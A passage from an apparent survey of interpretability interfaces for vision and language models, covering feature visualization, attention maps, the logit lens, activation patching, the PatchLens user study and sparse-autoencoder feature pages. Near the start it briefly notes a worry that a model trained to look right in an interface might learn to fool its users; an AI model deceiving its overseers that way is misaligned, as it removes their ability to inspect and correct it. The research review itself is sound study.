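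Olah and colleagues also suggested combinations that they hadn't built. Training examples could become another kind of atom, so that a user could ask which photographs contributed most to making the floppy-ear detector fire. If the network's weights became atoms too, people could use the interface to change the network, for instance by giving feedback on how it reached a decision as well as on the decision itself. They warned that training a model to look right in an interface might teach it to fool the people using the interface.

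### What the team doubted

One of the two main doubts the article raises about its own methods is whether a unit means the same thing from one image to the next, and whether its picture shows that meaning accurately. The team reported that they had checked GoogLeNet's neurons by generating pictures without a separate generative model, looking at photographs that activated a neuron to different degrees, and generating varied pictures for the same neuron. They found that many neurons passed, but not the ones that respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

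For such neurons, they suggested either showing several pictures or replacing the neurons with directions that separate the meanings better. Researchers have since pursued the second idea. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 visualization method to directions for concepts such as "pool table", and *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns one set of features to use across many images.

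The other doubt is that attribution may have no single correct answer when inputs interact. For example, if the Labrador score rises by 1 only when the network detects both a floppy ear and short fur, whichever feature is added second seems to deserve all the credit. Olah and colleagues replied that this matters little between neighbouring layers, because the relationship between them is close to linear. For layers further apart, they said that in their experience attribution to high-level features had been much more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they gave no measurements.

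### Later tests of the pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes generated pictures through the same units as real photographs. If a picture generated for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They generated pictures for the output categories of InceptionV1, where the correct meaning of each unit is known. They then compared activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories.

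The score stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A score of 0 means that the generated cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. This is a serious problem for the claim that such pictures explain how networks process real photographs, especially since the method was supposed to work best on this network. The test did not cover pictures for channels in middle layers, which the Labrador interface uses, so those could be better or worse.

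Geirhos and colleagues also proved more generally that, for an arbitrary network, a generated picture isn't guaranteed to show how a unit responds to other images. The picture shows roughly where the unit's response is highest, and we can usually infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point. Two units might have identical pictures because both respond most strongly to the same dog's head, even though one of them also responds at 90 per cent strength to cars. The proof doesn't show that the pictures are usually wrong. The researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

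They recommended using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always pairing it with real examples. That seems right, and it suits the 2018 design because a semantic dictionary is mainly useful for deciding what to look at next.

Newer networks have caused further problems for feature visualization. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generated pictures to raise the score of a chosen output category, then fed them back into the same network. When they used a method based on the 2017 article, ResNet50 assigned only 21.3 per cent of the pictures to the intended category, and many of the pictures consisted of repetitive patterns. Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, assigned 25.3 and 17.0 per cent to the intended category.

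VITAL collects photographs that strongly activate a unit, records how activations are distributed in earlier layers, and adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than trying to maximize the unit's activation. ResNet50 recognized 99.9 per cent of the resulting pictures. CLIP, a separate model, recognized 66.6 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent of real photographs and 6.7 per cent of pictures from the older method. The 58 participants in a user study also rated the new pictures more highly.

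When a visualization starts from photographs, it can include things that often appear alongside the feature, a problem that generated pictures were supposed to solve. If most photographs of birds contain grass, the picture for a beak detector may contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues deal with this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, which is a form of attribution. Their method thus uses attribution to produce the visualization, whereas the 2018 article showed the two together in an interface.

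### The Activation Atlas and Microscope

The most direct successors came from the same circle of researchers. Google and OpenAI researchers worked together on the Activation Atlas (Carter, 2019) to show what a layer can represent across a whole dataset, rather than what it detects in one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is the full article on this work.

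"Activation Atlas" (2019) ran a million images through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. It used UMAP, a dimensionality-reduction algorithm, to arrange the vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together. It then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, used feature visualization to generate an image of the average, and used attribution to label the cell with the category the average most supported. The map therefore combines the three methods that "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) complained were usually studied in isolation. Across the map for one middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, then to sand and water.

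Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to make predictions, which they tested. They compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark" and found that one of the shark cells looked partly like a baseball. They guessed that the network was using the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

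They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The answer switched to the predicted category about two times in five, or about half the time with the best corner and size for the patch. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering part of the whale. None of the tools in the previous section had produced a test like this, in which people used the display to predict a specific mistake and then counted how often it happened. The team said that they had picked the comparisons by hand and that automated methods find far more effective patches.

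Similar features appear in different places on the atlas's maps for different layers, and a user can't usefully compare the atlases of two slightly different models. Averaging over too large a grid cell can also hide a feature.

Microscope, which OpenAI released in April 2020, is closer to a reference book. It contains pictures of every neuron in a set of widely studied vision models, and each neuron has its own web address. InfoQ (2020), a software news site, reported that Microscope also included the dataset images that activated a unit most and the unit's responses to families of synthetic images. If a researcher claimed that a unit detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone could look up all three units and judge the claim.

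According to OpenAI, this cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, which was essential to discovering some unexpected features. Generating the pictures for a whole network can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, which many researchers could not afford. Reading the pictures was still slow. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

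The atlas and Microscope are evidence that the 2018 article's ideas were useful, but not that HCI researchers had adopted them, because Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah worked on all three.

### Summit

The clearest early counterexample came from visualization researchers at Georgia Tech. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, wanted to explain how a network recognizes a whole category. Users of the existing interfaces would have had to compare explanations for many photographs to find what they had in common. Summit does the comparison for them, in five steps:

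1. For every image in a category, it finds each channel's highest activation anywhere in the picture. The researchers chose the highest value over the average because they wanted to know whether a feature was present, not how much of the picture it filled.
2. In each layer it selects the most active channels, stopping when they account for 3 per cent of the layer's total. It then counts how many of the category's images selected each channel.
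3. It measures how much each channel received from every channel in the layer before, by applying the weights that connect the two and taking the highest value in the result. It records the five largest contributors for each image and counts those as well.
4. It joins the channels into a network diagram, using the second set of counts as the strength of the links, and scores them with Personalized PageRank. PageRank gives a high score to items that other high-scoring items link to, and the personalized version favours chosen starting points, here the channels with high counts from step 2.
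5. It keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5 per cent of the layer's total score, and draws them as an "attribution graph".

Step 3 is closely related to the attribution formula. Between neighbouring layers, the connecting weight is the rate at which the later unit's input changes with the earlier unit's activation, so multiplying the weight by that activation gives activation times gradient. Summit therefore applies attribution between neighbouring layers, where Olah and colleagues thought it most reliable. But because the graph keeps only the largest contributions, it tends to leave out channels that suppress others, and these can matter just as much to the network's answer.

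Each channel in the graph appears as its generated picture, which is larger when the channel was selected for more of the category's images. Pointing at a channel shows ten image patches that strongly activate it, and moving the pointer across the channel shows four more generated pictures. A map beside the graph places categories with similar channels close together.

Hohman and colleagues used Summit to study how InceptionV1 recognizes the tench, a fish. The early layers of the graph had no fish or water features but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. The researchers checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench. They then looked at the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people rarely hold, and found no detectors for people in its graph.

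The interface also exposed a fault in the team's method. Five channels appeared as important for every category the researchers checked, and one of these channels responded to the frame of the image. They excluded all five and regenerated every graph.

Summit meets the 2018 standard better than any earlier HCI tool. It uses feature visualization as a vocabulary, adapts attribution to work over thousands of images, and combines the results of both in a new kind of object that users can explore. One of its authors, Duen Horng Chau, had also worked on ActiVis, which the 2018 article cited as an example of work that had not engaged deeply with interpretability methods. Hohman and colleagues named the 2018 article among their inspirations. Summit came out in April 2019, so Olah and colleagues may have been right when they made their judgement, but it had started to go out of date within about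 a year.

Summit's graph shows that hand detectors are often active for photographs of tench and feed into later channels. Like the Labrador interface, it does not show how much the network depends on the features it displays. Hohman and colleagues could have tested this by covering the hands in a set of test photographs and measuring any drop in accuracy, but they report no such test. They had shown Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies with them, but the paper contains no user study.

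## Interfaces for language models: attention maps and hidden states read as words

The interfaces in the last section label hidden units with pictures. This suits image classifiers, because software can make any pixel slightly brighter and check whether a unit responds more. Text can't be changed this gradually, because words are discrete. Designers of interfaces for language models have mostly relied instead on attention weights, which link one word to another, and on hidden states translated into words.

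### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of text as a vector. A token can be part of a word (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens). Each layer adds to each token's vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding step scores the vector against a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It does this at every position, so the model predicts the next token after each token of the prompt, although a chat window shows only what follows the whole prompt. To generate a second token, the software appends the first to the prompt and runs the model again.

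Attention is the step that moves information between positions. In models that write text, a position can read from itself and earlier positions but never from later ones. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares its query q with each available key k:

score = (q · k) / √d

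Here d is the number of entries in the key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The head then outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights.

Suppose the text is "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", and a head is updating "She". The numbers below are invented, leave out the other tokens, and treat each value as a single number:

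| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| doctor | 1 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| She | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Most attention displays show only the attention weights, not how much each word contributes to the output. In one example, "nurse" gets almost three times as much weight as "doctor" but contributes less than a third as much to the output.

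### Displays of attention

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool for two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2. Its basic view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger attention weights. A second view shows every head's attention pattern as a thumbnail. The larger version of BERT has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. A third view breaks down the attention score between two tokens into the individual entries of the query and key vectors.

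Vig found a GPT-2 head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse", but when "He" replaced "She" in the same sentence, it attended more to "doctor". This matched the text that GPT-2 then generated, and Vig suggested that the head could be a source of gender bias. In another head, the weights faded with distance, largely regardless of the text's content, and a few entries in the query and key vectors seemed to cause the fading. Vig proposed that altering those entries could change how far back the head attends, but BertViz had no control for altering them.

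*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) combines an attention view with a search like the one in LSTMVis, which two of the three researchers had helped to build. The user selects a token, and the tool finds the 50 most similar hidden states in an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* and counts the parts of speech among the matches. In their main example, the researchers blanked out "escape" in a sentence about a girl who ran to a pub "to escape the din of her city". In an early layer, the state at the blank resembled the states of punctuation and words like "the". By layer 6 it mostly resembled verbs, and BERT's final predictions included "see" and "hear". A search on the combined output of the heads in layer 5 showed that they already encoded a verb with a direct object. No single head did, so a user looking at one head at a time would have missed it.

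*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), inspired in part by the Activation Atlas, shows an attention head's behaviour across many sentences at once. For each head, it plots the queries and keys from 200 sentences on one map, where a query tends to be near the keys it gives most weight to. Queries and keys often formed two separate clouds, so the team shifted all of a head's keys by the same vector before plotting them. This shift adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so the weights don't change. For example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0.

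AttentionViz shows all 144 heads of a model on one screen. Some of BERT's heads appeared as spirals, and closer inspection showed that they attended to tokens by position in the sentence. Many GPT-2 heads gave most of their attention to the first token, whatever it was. Earlier research had suggested that a head does this when the pattern it detects is absent, so a heavy line in an attention display can mean that the head is contributing almost nothing.

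Attention appeals to interface designers because the model already computes the weights, so nobody has to train or label anything, and because each line in an attention map is labeled at both ends with a word the user can read. The name probably helped too, since it suggests that the weights show what the model was thinking about. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which presents a teaching tool, describes attention as a prominent line of work among visual analytics tools for experts. However, the lines connect positions in the text, and by the middle of the network the state at a position such as "nurse" also contains information from the tokens before it and, in BERT, from those after it.

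### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention step. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and its gradient was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the weight and the effect of deleting the word was about 0.3.

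Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. One network had rated a film review as strongly negative, with a score of 0.01, while giving a large weight to "waste". A very different set of weights, which emphasized "was", produced the same score. If both sets explain the score equally well, highlighting "waste" is misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument based on replacing attention weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that no trained network had produced are weak evidence about the weights a network did learn. They also held that attention could offer *an* explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

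In supporting experiments, they forced networks to weight every word equally. On one news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 1) barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had little to explain there. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a simpler model that processed each word without its context and gave it attention weights it had not learned itself. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a rival network, which they had trained to make similar predictions using different attention. But on a second medical dataset, the rival's weights worked as well as the original network's.

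These experiments show that attention weights often carry information about which words matter for a task, which is weaker than showing why a network made a particular prediction. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. It cites a test in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance to see how soon the decision flipped. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone. This calculation is much the same as the attribution formula in the previous section.

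Later tests on transformers have not made attention displays look more reliable. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in several small language models. At its largest setting, the bonus raised the average weight on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. It had no measurable effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, mixed effects that roughly cancelled out on a third model, and possibly a harmful effect on a fourth. The bonus affected every head equally, so changing one particular head could still matter a lot. They confirmed the increase in weight only for tokens five positions away, although they measured predictions over longer distances.

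*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. These averages are too close for a user to tell from them which one came from the failures.

People still offer attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses them to pick out the sentences in a legal case that support a prediction, then removes those sentences and checks whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible way to use attention, as an easy source of guesses that are then tested separately. Hoover and colleagues warned in 2019 that relying on attention alone could produce faulty interpretations. Two of the experts whom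 Yeh and colleagues interviewed suggested adapting AttentionViz for causal tracing.

### The logit lens

Some designers stopped using attention weights altogether. van Aken and Löser (2020), in *VisBERT*, plotted the hidden state of each token as it changed from layer to layer while BERT answered questions. A plot of points still leaves the user to work out what each state contains. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, translates the states into words. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", it works like this:

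1. Run the model and save the state at every position after every layer.
2. Choose one of the saved states, such as the one at "of" halfway through the network.
3. Skip the remaining layers and apply the unembedding step to this state, as if it were the final one.
4. List the tokens with the highest probabilities.
5. Repeat for the other states and arrange the top tokens in a grid of positions and layers.

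Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with the stored vectors (0, 2) for "the", (1, 1) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "Rome". An early state of (0, 1) would give them scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the lens converts to a probability of 67 per cent for "the". If later layers moved the state to (2, 0), the scores would become 0, 2 and 4, and a user reading the layers in order would see the top prediction change from "the" to "Rome", with a probability of 87 per cent.

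The lens has an advantage over labels written by a person or another model, because it uses the model's own translation step. But the model normally applies that step only to the final layer's states. Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers can overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear near the top of the list. For instance, a state could encode that the next word must be a plural noun without favouring any particular noun. So "Rome" in a cell is evidence that the state points towards "Rome" in the output vocabulary, but it doesn't show that later layers use this. If "Rome" is absent, the model may still have identified the city.

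What the user reads also depends on how the designer translates the state. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, point out that models such as Llama and Mistral have one table of vectors for reading tokens in and another for writing them out. Early layers are easier to read with the input table and late layers with the output table, so their tool blends the two by default:

W = (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out

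At layer 8 of 32, the blend is three quarters input table and one quarter output table. If the user chooses a different table, the word in a cell may change even though the model's state has not.

InTraVisTo also lets the user replace a token inside a state. If e_old and e_new are the vectors for the old and new tokens, both scaled to length 1, the new state is:

h′ = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

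This removes the state's entire component along the old token's direction and adds an equal amount of the new token's direction. It is a form of steering in which the state determines the strength.

Brunello and colleagues tried this on a Mistral model that had reversed the digits of 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. Four layers from the end, the lens showed an 8 in one component's output that had not carried through to the answer. When they inserted an 8, the model wrote 432348313, which fixed the swapped digits but added a 3 at the end. They thought the extra digit might have appeared because the network would not itself have produced the inserted state at that layer.

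### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching reduces this problem by inserting a state that the model produced on another prompt. Lincroft and colleagues carry out the Eiffel Tower example from the first section on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They first run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and on the Colosseum prompt (the target). They then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the layer-20 state at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the layer-20 state from "Tower". The model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

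The two prompts need to be as similar as possible. If they also differed in grammar or length, the patch could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the landmark.

Patching this one state was enough to change the answer in the third run, but the model may also store the landmark's location at a second site. If it does, patching either site might change the answer, and erasing only one might have no effect. Layer 20 also may not matter for other landmarks. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts before drawing general conclusions.

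A patch that doesn't change the model's output is harder to interpret. The information may have been somewhere else in the model, or the pair of prompts may have been poorly chosen. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher learns something from this result, but a beginner can't tell it apart from a broken tool.

### From single words to sentences

One token is a very short description of a hidden state, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. Patchscopes, a generalization of activation patching, inserts the hidden state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe it. This prompt might give a few examples, such as "Syria: a country in the Middle East", and end with a placeholder. The software replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study, and the model continues the pattern with a description.

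Google researchers published a web page about the method in 2024, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* According to Lincroft and colleagues, its three case studies cover working out what a name refers to, extracting facts about it, and correcting failures in multi-step reasoning. Readers can explore prepared examples but can't run the method on their own prompts.

More recent methods train a model for this purpose instead of relying on a well-chosen prompt. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activation.

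These methods would suit an interface well because users could ask a question and read a reply. But the replies may be plausible without being faithful, since a model that writes fluent descriptions can fill gaps with likely guesses. Even if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from a description, some statements in the description may be false. An interface could help by letting users edit the description, turn it back into an activation, and see whether the original model's output changes as expected.

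### PatchLens and the workshop behind it

PatchLens puts the logit lens and activation patching in a web browser for people with no machine-learning background. Before designing it, Lincroft and colleagues ran the workshop mentioned in the first section, where thirteen philosophy graduate students learned the logit lens from a programming notebook and then applied it to their own questions.

Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote a prompt that listed pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. Another student generated more graphs than they could read.

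Participants also had trouble with the standard display, a heatmap. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and the group struggled to connect the grid with the model's running state. Many were confused that the model makes a prediction at every position. Some, mainly those who had been most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how language models work.

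In PatchLens, each row of the grid is a token in the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell contains the top token from the logit lens. Clicking on a cell opens a ranked list of tokens and highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it. To patch, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of another's. A third grid then shows the results, with colour distinguishing the cells that changed from those the patch didn't reach. The models run on remote servers, so users can work with models much larger than a browser could hold.

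Lincroft and colleagues kept the ordinary logit lens because more accurate versions need separate training for every model and would add a step for users to learn. They also limited patching to one state at a time. Ten more philosophy students tried an early version, and nine of them gave it an average usability score of 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The team then moved more of the instructions into the tool.

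### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, which runs GPT-2 in the browser and animates the path from input text to the probabilities of the next token. Users can edit the text and adjust how randomly the model picks tokens, but they can't alter a hidden state. Lincroft and colleagues report that, in an earlier evaluation, Transformer Explainer's users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had used blog posts or videos. Other teaching tools offer less control. The tool in *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026), for example, replays recorded runs of several models on preselected prompts.

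The study randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to one of the two tools. Participants then answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, and 61 remained in the analysis.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
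| Distinct prompts of their own | 211 | 27 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

Scores were 1.22 questions lower with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −2.78 to 0.34). This result is inconclusive and does not show that the tools taught equally well. The data are compatible with no difference or with a lead of more than two questions for Transformer Explainer, but are hard to reconcile with a PatchLens lead of even half a question. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. Every version of the analysis put Transformer Explainer ahead, although the gap shrank to 0.54 when the team put back six people they had excluded. If one tool does produce higher scores on this test, it is more likely to be Transformer Explainer.

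The test also left out much of what makes PatchLens different. Lincroft and colleagues limited the questions to things that either tool could teach, such as whether a model looks up its answers or generates them. They did not ask what a successful patch shows, or how a state can contain information that the model doesn't use. About a quarter of the gap came from one question that relied on the word "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the main PatchLens tutorial. People took the test only once, after using the tool, so it can't measure how much anyone learned. And because the tools differed in their tutorials, models and displays, even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of patching.

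PatchLens users may also have been less aware of what they hadn't understood. They rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly (57 per cent against 67 per cent). The difference in self-ratings could easily have arisen by chance.

The difference in prompt writing is large, but it doesn't measure curiosity alone, because the tools also differed in how much they encouraged people to write prompts. Each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggested that users try a prompt of their own, and the tool shows nothing until someone runs one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and 26 of the 27 prompts its users wrote extended that sentence. Many PatchLens users adapted the tutorial's examples. After seeing a prompt that showed the model had no memory of earlier conversations, one person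 tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This suggests that people explore more when a tool gives them example questions to adapt, which is useful to designers whether or not patching itself played a part.

The groups clearly differed on only one of four ratings of the experience, mental demand. Ten PatchLens users rated it below 7, compared with two Transformer Explainer users. In written comments, about a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging and still didn't think it had worked. 45 per cent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with about a tenth of PatchLens users.

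### The four questions

| Question | BertViz, exBERT and AttentionViz | PatchLens |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal unit? | Attention heads, plus query and key vectors or hidden states in some views | The state at one layer and position |
| Where does its meaning come from? | Patterns the user spots, or matches in an annotated corpus | The model's own vocabulary, through the logit lens |
| Does one result feed the next? | Partly: exBERT searches from a selected token or head, and AttentionViz links its maps to single sentences | Yes: the lens labels the states that the user patches, and displays the result |
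| Can the user intervene? | Only by changing the input | Yes, on one state at a time |

PatchLens does better on the last two questions than any interface in the earlier sections, including Summit. It uses the logit lens to make an internal quantity readable enough to work with, much as the Labrador interface uses feature visualization, and adds the test that the Labrador interface lacked.

Its weak point is that a drag copies the entire state, including everything the lens leaves out, although Lincroft and colleagues write that "the tokens a learner reads are the tokens they manipulate". In their example, the top token in the cell at "Tower" was "France", with "Paris" only third, yet patching that state into the Colosseum prompt produced "Paris". A user could easily conclude that the model had received "France" and worked out the capital, when the state may already have contained enough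 to identify the Eiffel Tower. Replacing only the "France" part of the state, as InTraVisTo's formula allows, would test the label more directly, but it would give the model a state that it might never produce itself.

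## Interfaces for learned features and circuits

Before a tool can show or change only the part of a hidden state that stands for "France", it has to split the state into meaningful parts. Many individual neurons are impossible to label clearly, so they are poor candidates for these parts.

### Why single neurons make poor units

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a tool plotted this neuron's activation as a line, as LSTMVis does, a user who saw the line rise wouldn't know which of the four had caused it. A slider for the neuron would turn up all four together.

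One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this causes little confusion because most features are absent from most texts, so features such as Korean and web requests seldom appear together.

Training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. The network predicts the next token for four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with a different correct token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but has to split its probability equally among three tokens for the other texts, so the average penalty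 is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network splits its probability between two tokens for every text, which lowers the average penalty to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours this neuron over the one that fires only for A.

The team had hoped to train networks in which each neuron had a single meaning. But even when they let only one neuron fire at a time, people couldn't interpret the neurons cleanly. So the team decided to train the network normally and look for a better description of its activations afterwards.

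### Rewriting a state as a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy an activation vector by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For an activation vector x, it computes:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and f is usually a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry in z is the activation of one feature. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation and adds the results to produce the copy, x̂.

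Training makes the copy accurate while keeping most features off. One common way is to minimize this sum:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the copying error and the second penalizes feature activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Other versions instead limit how many features can be active at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned feature directions for legal text (1, 0), Korean text (0, 1) and web requests (0.6, 0.8). A new passage produces the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder could reconstruct these exactly as 3 units of legal text plus 4 of Korean text, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 units of web request, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the second description. A user looking at the features would therefore see a single entry for a web request instead of two ambiguous neuron values, 3 and 4.

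This relies on the sparser description being the right one. A Korean legal document could produce the same state, and the autoencoder would then misidentify it as a web request.

Lists of features can get long. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Each autoencoder rewrites a state of 2,304 numbers using 16,384 features, which makes about 426,000 features across the model's 26 layers. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features for a single layer of 512 neurons.

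Interpretability researchers also looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder had found good features, but didn't find a satisfactory one. A low reconstruction error shows that the features preserve information, but not that people can interpret any of them. Someone had to inspect the features, so the researchers built their own interface for this.

### The feature page

The standard interface is a page for each feature, which usually has these parts:

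| Part | How the software makes it | What it helps a user judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | Runs the model over a large collection of text and keeps the passages where the feature is strongest | What sets the feature off |
| Histogram | Counts how often the feature reaches each level of activation | Whether strong activations are typical or rare |
| Promoted words | Applies the model's unembedding step to the feature's direction | What the feature makes the model more likely to write |
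| Automatic label | Asks another language model to describe the top texts | Which pages are worth opening |
| Steering box | Adds a multiple of the feature's direction while the model writes | Whether the output changes as the label predicts |

Two of these parts reuse methods from earlier sections. The promoted words come from applying the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of to a hidden state, and the steering box uses h′ = h + αv, where v is that direction.

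Anthropic published a feature browser with the 2023 paper. For each feature in 90 dictionaries, or learned sets of features, it showed the texts that activated the feature and the feature's effects on the output. A second view listed every feature active on each token of 25 texts, and a third placed features on a map. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who had worked on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, were among the paper's authors.

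Callum McDougall's open-source library sae-vis then let other researchers make similar pages for their own models. It also had a view that ranked the features scoring highest on a given prompt. Neuronpedia, a website Johnny Lin launched in 2023, used the library to build a public collection of feature pages, where users can test a feature on their own text and use it to steer the model. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this history and say that, to their knowledge, Anthropic's browser was the first visualization tool for ranking and exploring SAE features.

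The format has continued to change with the methods. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced pages for a Python-writing model whose units are meaningful at both positive and negative activations. One of its neurons is strongly negative on the function name "sorted" and strongly positive on the keyword "for", so a page that showed only positive examples would miss its response to "sorted".

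### ConceptViz

A feature page helps users work out what a given feature, such as feature 983, means. But users are more likely to start with a concept, such as plants, and want to know which of 426,000 features represents it. ConceptViz, which came out about two years after Anthropic's browser, starts from the concept. Its six views follow a workflow that Li and colleagues call identification, interpretation and validation.

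In their example, a user types "plant", and a language model suggests a fuller query about cultivation and agriculture. The second view helps the user choose a layer. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels best match the query, ranks the layers by how many features from each set they contain, and averages each layer's three ranks. A layer ranked first, third and second would score 2. The user picks layer 4 and moves to the third view, a map of that layer's features. One of the highlighted points is feature 983, "references to plants and plant-related topics".

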